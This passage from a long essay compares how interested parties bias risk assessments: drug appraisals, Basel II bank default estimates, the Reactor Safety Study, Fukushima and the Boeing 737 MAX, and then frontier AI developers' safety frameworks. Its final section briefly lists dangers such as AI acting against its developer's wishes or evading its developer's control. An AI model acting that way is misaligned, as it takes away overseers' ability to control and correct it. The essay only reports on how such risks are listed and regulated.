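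Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, used to commission a university group to assess each drug in addition to the manufacturer's own assessment. Earlier research had shown that manufacturers estimated lower costs per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) than the university groups did. Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, tried to find out why, using the 32 of NICE's first 82 appraisals that had comparable data. They split each result into the costs and benefits of the new drug and those of the treatment it was compared with.

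| Estimate | Appraisals in which the manufacturer's figure was higher |
|---|---|
| Cost of the new drug | 9 of 32 |
| Cost of the comparator | 14 of 32 |
| Benefit of the new drug | 13 of 29 |
| Benefit of the comparator | 7 of 29 |

If neither side were biased, the manufacturer's figure would be higher about half the time. The share differed significantly from half only for the cost of the new drug and the benefit of the comparator. On the whole, the manufacturers claimed less benefit for the comparator than the university groups did, but no more for their own drugs. Reviewers who concentrate on a company's claims about its own product could easily miss this.

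Chauhan and colleagues had hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices or the rate at which a disease progresses. They gave up because the two models in each appraisal differed too much in structure, a problem similar to the one the ASSURANCE organisers had with the ammonia store. They could compare only the time horizons, which did not differ systematically. The manufacturer's was longer in 12 appraisals, the university group's was longer in 9, and the two were equal in 9.

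In Canada's reviews of cancer drugs, independent panels took the manufacturer's own model, changed whatever they disagreed with and recalculated the result, giving a low and a high estimate. This made the gap between the manufacturers' results and the panels' easier to trace. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. The manufacturers' estimates averaged 134,000 Canadian dollars per QALY, the panels' low estimates 166,000 and their high estimates 365,000. At a limit of $100,000, the number of uses worth funding was 25 by the manufacturers' estimates, 16 by the panels' low estimates and 4 by their high estimates.

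The manufacturers and the panels largely agreed about costs but disagreed about benefits. The panels objected most often to the time horizon, in 50 of the 73 cases, and shortened it in 49 of them. Some manufacturers had projected survival thirty or forty years ahead for cancers where clinicians considered this implausible. The panels' next most common objection, in 36 cases, was to the numbers used to convert states of health into QALYs. They objected to what they called "model structure" in only five cases.

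The time horizon is a matter of scope, so this is some of the best statistical evidence that interested parties gain from choices other than individual numbers. But the count doesn't measure how far each objection moved the result. Shortening the horizon is also partly a convenient way to remove an over-optimistic survival curve, and an analyst could instead correct the curve itself. The count of five may also understate problems with structure because, as Saluja and colleagues point out, reviewers can change inputs and horizons much more easily than they can rebuild a model. They cite an earlier count for the same agency in which 36% of submissions had structural problems.

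Other reviewers have made similar corrections. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (2022) covers cancer drugs. Manufacturers' estimates of benefit averaged 1.30 QALYs across 32 submissions to the Canadian agency, while the agency's own estimates averaged 0.78 across the 28 submissions for which it gave one. At NICE, the averages were 1.17 and 0.68.

The reviewers could be wrong. A drug's real cost-effectiveness may become clear only after years of use, and a public agency may lean towards caution because somebody has to pay for the drug. Saluja and colleagues think a consistent bias is unlikely, since the panels were made up of different academics who worked for neither the manufacturers nor the payers. But the panels' high estimates were deliberately pessimistic, which helps explain why the manufacturers' estimates were lower in every case. The panels'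 low estimates are a fairer comparison, and the manufacturers' estimates were below those in 52 cases and above them in 14.

Japanese assessments come closer to separating structure from numbers, because each manufacturer agrees with the public assessment body on the patient groups and comparators before modelling begins. *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment* (Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues, 2025) examined all 31 drugs assessed individually by March 2025, covering 74 patient groups. Although the two sides had agreed on the comparators, the manufacturers found the drug good value for 53 of the groups and the public body for 32.

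Hirano and colleagues could identify what the public body recalculated for 17 of the drugs. It changed estimates of treatment outcomes for 11 drugs and of quality of life for 8, but changed the model's settings for only one. It changed no settings for the six drugs with the largest disagreements. This counts against the idea that interested parties influence results mainly through model structure. Some corrections were unrelated to slant, such as the updates for new official prices that seven drugs needed.

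But the list omits 13 drugs that were compared only on cost for at least one group of patients. Japan compares only costs when the assessment finds no proven benefit over the comparator. Whether to count a benefit is a structural question, and the two sides disagreed about it for 16 groups of patients, sometimes because they relied on different trials. Hirano and colleagues may therefore have left out the cases in which structure mattered most. They recommend clearer guidance and more flexible assessment. Two of them work for the drug company Pfizer, which funded the study.

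Even a perfect comparison of this kind would leave the motive uncertain. A manufacturer's analysts may sincerely believe in a drug their colleagues have worked on for ten years. Because the analysts always have the same stake in the drug, researchers cannot observe what they would do without it.

### When a bank's estimate starts to cost it money

A change in banking rules came much closer to providing that test. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older rules, the requirement for an ordinary company loan did not depend on how risky the bank thought the borrower was. Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Banks generally want to hold less capital,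 so they gain by reporting a low probability.

German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also had to report default probabilities for the loans they had not yet moved, although these estimates did not affect their capital requirements. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the new system.

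Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, one of which had moved the loan to the new system while the other had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. In the same year, the reported probability was 22% to 29% lower when it counted towards the bank's capital requirement. One bank having safer borrowers cannot explain the gap, because both estimates were for the same company. Selective publication is not a problem either, because banks had to report all their loans above a certain size.

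The averages for all the banks' loans between 2008 and 2012 point the same way.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Yearly share of loans that defaulted | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported less risk for the loans that defaulted more often, yet charged more interest on them. Behn and colleagues take the higher interest rates as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. They calculate that using actual default rates would have required the banks to hold another €34.7 billion in capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

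Banks first moved the portfolios whose models had the most data, and supervisors held back the weaker models, so the order was not random. This should have made the estimates under the new system more accurate. Behn and colleagues also compared loans within the new system, where the order of the move could not matter. Banks that were shorter of capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same borrower in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for income.

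The banks do not seem to have altered old estimates, since the reported probability of default on existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the new system. The problem was worst in new loans. Default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. Loans outside the new system showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, out of the model's inputs. Nobody observed them doing so, but a supervisor would find it hard to detect. It would resemble leaving a hazard out of a risk model, except that the omission would be hidden in the estimated probability.

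Interest rates count against a more innocent explanation for the new loans, which is that banks competed for them. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win the business, so that bank's estimate of the risk will tend to be too low even if every bank is honest. But a bank that sincerely believed a borrower was safe would have reason to charge it less, and rates were higher under the new system, even for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

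### Several banks, one loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and American supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

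As with the ammonia store, this spread alone is not evidence of motive. But the banks with the least capital tended to report the lowest probabilities. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, and across whole portfolios the difference between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point. A bank could have both low capital and low estimates because its managers are relaxed about risk, so Plosser and Santos tested this by following individual banks over time. A given bank reported lower estimates relative to its peers when its own capital was lower, which a permanent difference in attitude cannot explain.

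They also considered whether banks with little capital were simply choosing loans they believed to be unusually safe. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves and so had less freedom to choose. It was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, where more public information leaves less room for a convenient judgment. The estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, which is consistent with the banks knowing things about their borrowers that they left out of the reported figures.

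The difference between safe and risky borrowers is weaker evidence than it looks that banks understate risk to save capital. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small cut in a low probability of default saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues expected banks to understate these probabilities most, and they did. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a greater effect on estimates for risky borrowers. They considered this consistent with the incentive too, because a bank needs a larger cut there to save the same amount of capital. The results are compatible, since the German comparison is mainly proportional and the American one is in percentage points. But the incentive could explain either result, so neither adds much support for it. The comparisons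 of the same borrower and of the same bank over time are much stronger evidence.

### What the rules left open

The banking studies provide the clearest statistical evidence that having a stake in a risk estimate changes it. They count against the claim that interested parties exert their influence mainly through model structure, because banks understated the probability of default, which is clearly a parameter, by enough to matter for the stability of the financial system. The parameter was not especially easy to police, either. Supervisors examined the models one at a time and did not see the loan interest rates, so they lacked the comparisons that later exposed the problem.

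The banks had little opportunity to manipulate anything else, however, because regulators had written the capital formula, fixed its horizon at one year and defined what the banks had to estimate. The banks designed the models that produced their estimates, but they needed permission to change them. Under an advanced version of the rules, banks could also estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Loans under that version had lower reported risk and higher actual losses than loans under the basic version, although the differences were not statistically reliable once Behn and colleagues controlled for both bank and borrower. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler requirements such as leverage ratios, which do not depend on a bank's own assessment of its risks.

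The drug assessments fit a similar explanation. Japan settles the comparator in advance, and most of the corrections that Hirano and colleagues could list concerned numbers. Canadian manufacturers chose their own time horizons, and the panels objected to those more than to anything else. The countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a proper test, but it suggests that interested parties use whichever choices the rules leave to them and don't particularly favor choices about model structure.

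## What accident investigations show about excluded scenarios

Nuclear meltdowns and new airliners are too rare for researchers to look for patterns across them, as they can with thousands of loans or drug models. But official investigators can demand the memos, emails and test records behind a single assessment. The Reactor Safety Study, the Fukushima nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX are three of the best-documented cases. In these cases, analysts never modelled some of the dangerous scenarios and gave others low estimates. In Japan, analysts calculated one scenario fairly accurately and then kept it out of the official assessment.

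### Sabotage, earthquakes and fire in the Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972. Its nuclear programme was deeply controversial, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and one of its officials wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC, which had taken over as regulator, published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

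After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the fault-tree and event-tree method sound but raised many objections to how the study had used it.

| Hazard | How the study treated it | What the review group thought |
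|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Never calculated | A proper omission, because nobody could estimate the probability with confidence |
| Earthquakes | Modelled, with a very small contribution to the risk | The calculation contained errors, and the true contribution was unknown |
| Fires | Not treated as an important cause of accidents | Unconvinced that fires hardly mattered |
| Failure to shut the reactor down | Modelled, with a disputed probability | The way of choosing the probability was "most deplorable" |

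The study's team openly left out sabotage, for a reason unrelated to who was paying. The assessments of gas terminals also left it out, whoever had commissioned them. But the omission could have mattered. The sociologist Freudenburg (1992) suggested in *Nothing Recedes Like Success* that the yearly odds of terrorist activity at a controversial facility might be well over one in a hundred. If they were one in a hundred, and one attempt in 200 melted the core, sabotage alone would double the study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown. As the review group pointed out, nobody knew either figure.

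For common-cause failures, the study's analysts used a numerical average to settle a question about model structure, namely whether safety systems fail independently or together. If two systems each fail once in a thousand attempts, both fail once in a million attempts if the failures are independent, and once in a thousand if they always fail together. The analysts often did not know which limit was closer to the truth, so they took the geometric mean, here about one in 32,000. For a failure to shut the reactor down, the limits were a factor of a million apart, so the estimate was a thousand times lower than the upper limit. Lewis and colleagues objected that the lower limit had no relevance to how shutdown systems fail.

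The analysts used the same method for earthquakes, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. They assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted, but forgot to account for the number of possible pairs. Other researchers accounted for mistakes in design and construction and calculated that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The study did include earthquakes, so a reader checking its list of hazards would have found nothing missing.

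In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The analysts added a calculation to an appendix that put the chance of such a fire melting the core at one in 300. In it, they estimated a 63% chance that four important valves would have failed earlier than they did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air, which was not a matter of chance. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

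The review group could not say whether correcting all this would have raised or lowered the overall estimate, only that the study's error range, a factor of five, was certainly too narrow. The study had also left out things that reduce risk, above all trained operators' ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. One arbitrary statistical adjustment, called smoothing, raised the estimated risk, and Lewis and colleagues remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply drawing on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study had understated the risk by a factor of less than four at most, and had probably overstated it. The industry had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the errors in both directions make it hard to argue that the study team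 simply chose whatever made reactors look safe.

### A missing chapter and a soothing summary

The review group also looked into an accusation of dishonesty. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear safety, pointed to two memos in which Gilbert, a member of the study team, described two ways of dealing with quality control at reactors. The team could gather only evidence that quality control was adequate, or it could examine the defects that government inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred the second approach, but the published study left out the section on quality control.

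The team said the section had turned out not to be relevant. Gilbert gave the review group a different reason. He thought the inspectors' findings should reassure the public, but that opponents of nuclear power could also use them to support their "worst fears". He thought the team's leaders had been right to leave them out. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge of dishonesty, though they strongly disapproved of the team even considering the first approach. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the group's seven members, dissociated himself from that part of the report.

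Gilbert's account is evidence of an institutional motive, because it concerns how the material would affect the study's audience. But it is one person's later explanation, and the omitted material was a discussion of inspections rather than a pathway deleted from an event tree. The subject still mattered to the model, because the method leaves out faults in design and construction unless they show up in the records of component failures, as Lewis and colleagues noted. They listed several such faults that had recently come to light at American reactors.

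The clearest slant was in the executive summary, which far more people read than the study itself. It compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes, hurricanes and other hazards, but its reactor figures included only people who would die soon after an accident, not the later cancer deaths that the full study had also calculated. This choice of which harms to show made nuclear power look safer without any change to the model or its parameters. Several reviewers of the draft asked for the graph labels to read "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the staff did not change them. Lewis and colleagues described the summary's tone as soothing. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement it had given the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

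### The wave that TEPCO had calculated

The four oldest reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, stood about 10 metres above the sea. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), raised this figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, using a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactors melted down.

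TEPCO had known for almost three years that such a wave was possible. The society's method did not include a large tsunami-generating earthquake off Fukushima, but in 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts had concluded that one could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that part of Japan. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. An executive decided to ask the society to study the question further before the company changed its defences. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

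The effects of a flood were also known. In 2006 a study group of regulators and power companies had considered a wave one metre higher than the ground at one of the plant's newer reactors, and found that the reactor would lose all power. Engineers had therefore modelled the wave in one study and the damage in another, but TEPCO put neither into its safety case, the set of analyses an operator uses to show a regulator that a plant is safe. TEPCO treated the wave calculation as provisional, so the official assessment left the wave out altogether rather than giving it an unreasonably low probability.

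Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident, which reported in 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. It concluded that TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they could interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. It also found that regulators had told power companies they need not consider a long loss of all power, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. This is unusually direct evidence that interested parties helped exclude a scenario.

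In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put more emphasis on habit. It described a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. It also noted that TEPCO took no temporary precautions after its higher estimates and that the regulator demanded none. The two explanations are compatible. TEPCO could say it was following an accepted method, but power companies had paid for the research behind that method, and their employees sat on the committee that produced it.

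Using the higher estimate would probably have helped, even without a sea wall, which would have taken years to build. An air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor escaped the flood and supplied enough power to keep two reactors safe, so placing more generators and switchgear out of reach of the water might have saved the others. At the Tokai plant further south, the owner had responded to a higher local estimate by raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres, and the wave there reached about 5.4 metres. The work was not quite finished and one pump flooded, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

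### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

Boeing's engineers considered the malfunction that led to the two 737 MAX crashes, but they assumed pilots would deal with it. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the crashes killed 346 people.

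According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. This level, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meant that the crew might have more work or less control over the aircraft. The classification depended on pilots quickly recognising the problem, counteracting it with the normal controls and, if it continued, switching off the motor that moved the tail.

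Boeing tested MCAS in a simulator by moving the tail as the system would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once. The NTSB's director of aviation safety told reporters that this was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

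Boeing had therefore modelled the malfunction without including what was most likely to accompany it, and had in effect assumed that pilots would never respond slowly or wrongly. On the two flights that crashed, and on an earlier flight whose crew regained control, none of the pilots responded as Boeing had assumed.

There is good evidence that the assumption about pilots came from an accepted rule. Boeing used the assumption for all its aircraft models, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, told manufacturers in its guidance to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls. The NTSB was worried enough about this guidance to recommend that the FAA have manufacturers re-examine other airliners too. If aircraft from several manufacturers have the same gap, the commercial pressures on one of them cannot fully explain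 it.

But Boeing also had evidence that the assumption could fail, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". An internal document from 2015 recorded this and a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Boeing updated the document six times by 2018 but did not give the test result to the FAA, and no specific FAA rule required it to. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another engineer wrote that a pilot could end up fighting MCAS until the tail was badly out of position, as happened on both flights.

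### What Boeing's emails say about money

Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which would have added to the cost. In 2013 employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the Boeing employees authorised to do certification work on behalf of the FAA agreed. The reason, according to an entry in a company database, was that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". In 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

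These documents establish a commercial motive for making MCAS look like a small change. They do not show that anyone chose the assumption about pilots' reactions, or the classification "major", for the same reason. But Boeing was relying on pilots to recognise the malfunction of a system that it had kept out of their manual, and each decision made the other worse. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said it was difficult to know whether Boeing had been deceptive or had shown poor judgment. Boeing maintained that the 2013 team had recommended keeping the name MCAS, which is true of the name's internal use. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were also investigating the FAA and wanted to change the law.

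A malfunction's classification determines how reliable the system has to be and what training pilots need. American certification rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had classified the malfunction as catastrophic, it could hardly have let MCAS depend on one sensor. After the crashes, the company redesigned MCAS to use two.

### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

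Investigators read the evidence already knowing how the accident happened. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and a few emails stand out because the aircraft later crashed in the way they described. Boeing's engineers presumably expressed as much worry in emails about parts that never failed, which no committee has had reason to read.

A warning is stronger evidence if it was specific and reached somebody who could act on it, as TEPCO's calculation did. That calculation, which estimated a 15.7-metre tsunami, was one of several and assumed a kind of earthquake that nobody had ever recorded off Fukushima. Even with such a warning, judges have disagreed about what the company's executives should have concluded. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. In 2025 a higher court overturned that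 order, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two executives in a separate criminal case.

The review of the Reactor Safety Study is less open to this objection, because Lewis and colleagues finished it in September 1978. Six months later, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania became the first large commercial reactor in the United States to melt down, after a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had included this kind of accident and named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. But including a scenario helps prevent an accident only if readers act on it, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these contributors.

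Another objection is that nobody investigates an exclusion that does no harm. Lewis and colleagues made the related point about Browns Ferry that something improbable will happen if there are enough opportunities. They noted that a bridge player dealt thirteen spades may get into the newspapers, but that hand is no less likely than any other. Suppose the assessments of 440 reactors each leave out a hazard that would cause a meltdown at that reactor once in 10,000 years. Most people would call that a reasonable omission for a single plant. Over thirty years, there would still be a 73% chance that it would cause at least one meltdown, and investigators would then find that the analysts had ignored the cause.

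Accidents may also come disproportionately from scenarios that analysts left out, because engineers tend to fix the problems they find through modeling. The Reactor Safety Study found that a faulty arrangement of valves contributed most to the risk of a meltdown at one type of reactor, and by 1978 plant owners had dealt with it. Accident reports will therefore exaggerate how often exclusions are dangerous. They can show that interested parties sometimes keep a scenario out of an assessment, as happened in Japan, but not how common this is or whether those parties gain more from it than from adjusting numbers.

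Investigators also choose a scope. Freudenburg observes that official inquiries often name individual workers' mistakes as the underlying cause of an accident, when a poor match between people and machinery might be a better description. An inquiry into the 737 MAX crashes that examined only the pilots' actions would have missed the assumption about how fast they would react.

### The analysts' reply

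Risk analysts reply that every model leaves something out, and that omissions are legitimate if analysts disclose and explain them. Lewis and colleagues accepted this argument for leaving out sabotage. They wanted reasonable assurance that the missing accident sequences add little to the risk. In the three years since the Reactor Safety Study appeared, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple its estimate, although some members of the group had a nagging feeling that one would turn up. Freudenburg thought that risk assessments deserved much less confidence than they received, but he considered most of the people who produce them honest and careful. He blamed the gaps on a shortage of social scientists, who might have asked how organisations change over the decades they run a dangerous plant.

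This is a good defence of the decision on sabotage, because any reader of the full study could find that decision and dispute it. It is a weaker defence of TEPCO, because the regulator could not learn from the company's safety case that it left out a wave of 15.7 metres. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were an intermediate case. The FAA knew about them, since they followed its own guidance, but it did not know about the test pilot who had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

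Analysts can also point out that risk assessments have become broader. In the late 1980s the NRC updated and extended the Reactor Safety Study with a new study of five plants, and in 1989 it set up a special committee to review the work, which answered one of the main complaints about the original. The new study included fires and earthquakes at two of the plants. In 1991 the NRC asked the operators of all American plants to examine such events, and at some plants the risk from fire or earthquakes was comparable with the risk from all internal failures. The profession had been willing to correct itself, and the results showed that doubts about the original study's low risk estimates were justified. But the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that later assessments still assumed that reactor vessels could not fail, that ageing did no damage, and that workers made fewer mistakes than they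 actually did.

The timing of such improvements is weak evidence of why a gap existed, because an accident changes both what people know and what they stand to lose. The rules on pilots' reactions are better evidence, because the problem was known long before the crashes. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry concluded that the methods for judging how pilots respond to failures were unsatisfactory. Seventeen years later, the NTSB found that better methods probably existed but that the FAA still did not require manufacturers to use them.

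## Scope and scenarios in AI developers' own risk assessments

TEPCO and Boeing used methods that a professional society or a regulator had accepted. Companies that build the most advanced, or frontier, AI models mostly write their own methods, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such documents in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

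A framework starts with a list of severe dangers, such as biological attacks. For each danger, the developer describes a capability threshold, which is something a model would have to be able to do before the danger became much greater. The developer then tests its models. A model needs stronger safeguards if

cᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one danger i on the list

where cᵢ is the capability that the developer measures and tᵢ is the threshold. The safeguards might be filters that block dangerous requests, or better protection against theft. The developer promises to have them in place before it releases the model or, at the highest thresholds, before it trains the model any further.

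The list plays the same role as the initiating events in the chemical plant's model. If a danger is missing from it, no test result can trigger a safeguard against that danger. Numbers matter here as well, because a developer could also pass a model by underestimating its capability or setting the threshold for safeguards too high. But very few of the numbers in a framework are probabilities, and most mark the point at which a danger begins to count.

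### The dangers each developer lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list noticeably different dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was still using its thresholds in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The table compares their lists with the dangers named in the EU's Code of Practice and in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

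| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Named | Named, if no human oversees the AI |
| Manipulation of people | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Added in 2025 | Named | Not named |
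| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not named separately | Not named |
| AI that acts against its developer's wishes | Under research | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. Analysts must be able to describe a causal pathway to the harm and measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

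OpenAI introduced these criteria in April 2025 and removed persuasion from its list in the same revision. It wrote that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", that many of them needed society-wide solutions, and that it already prohibited political manipulation with its products. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Because OpenAI wrote the criteria and removed the category at the same time, the criteria provide little independent justification for the removal. Its 2023 framework had described a critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which would presumably be severe by most definitions.

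OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics because, it said, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". This measurement problem is believable, but it means a danger can lose its threshold because the developer can't test for it.

Five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added manipulation to the dangers it covered (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The new category was for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. In 2026 it merged its category for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, with its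 category for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic has no thresholds for manipulation or cyberattacks. Its 2025 policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the 2026 rewrite kept only the chemical and biological ones. Anthropic states that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and should stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects.

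### Where the law sets the boundary

Companies that sign the EU code must assess the risks it names and look for others. For each systemic risk they identify, they must write scenarios and model how the harm would come about. OpenAI signed the code, so its European assessment must cover persuasion even though its own framework no longer does.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The single-incident limit excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents.

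The minimum size of harm that counts also limits an assessment's scope. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage to property and injured nobody could be a catastrophe under the Californian definition, yet it would fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, and handles the legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The same model can therefore go through two assessments with different scopes, one of which the company chose.

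The law explains little of the difference between the three companies' own lists, because all three face the same rules. The EU's code, published two months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list, may have encouraged that change, but OpenAI did not put persuasion back on its own list. The law also leaves most of a risk model's structure open, so two companies could both comply with the duty to model cyberattacks and choose entirely different attackers, targets and methods.

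### Baselines and rivals

OpenAI decides whether a danger is new by comparing it with what people could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up research, it compares the pace of research with that of 2024. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

Comparing each model with the same baseline year shows how small increases in risk add up. If each of ten successive models raises the number of successful cyberattacks by 5%, the tenth looks almost harmless compared with the ninth, but the total increase from the level before the first model is 63%.

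Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable in absolute terms, whatever other companies did. Its policy now lets it argue partly from marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models unavoidably impose. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". To use the marginal risk argument, Anthropic must also report the absolute risk, compare its safeguards with its rivals', and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors.

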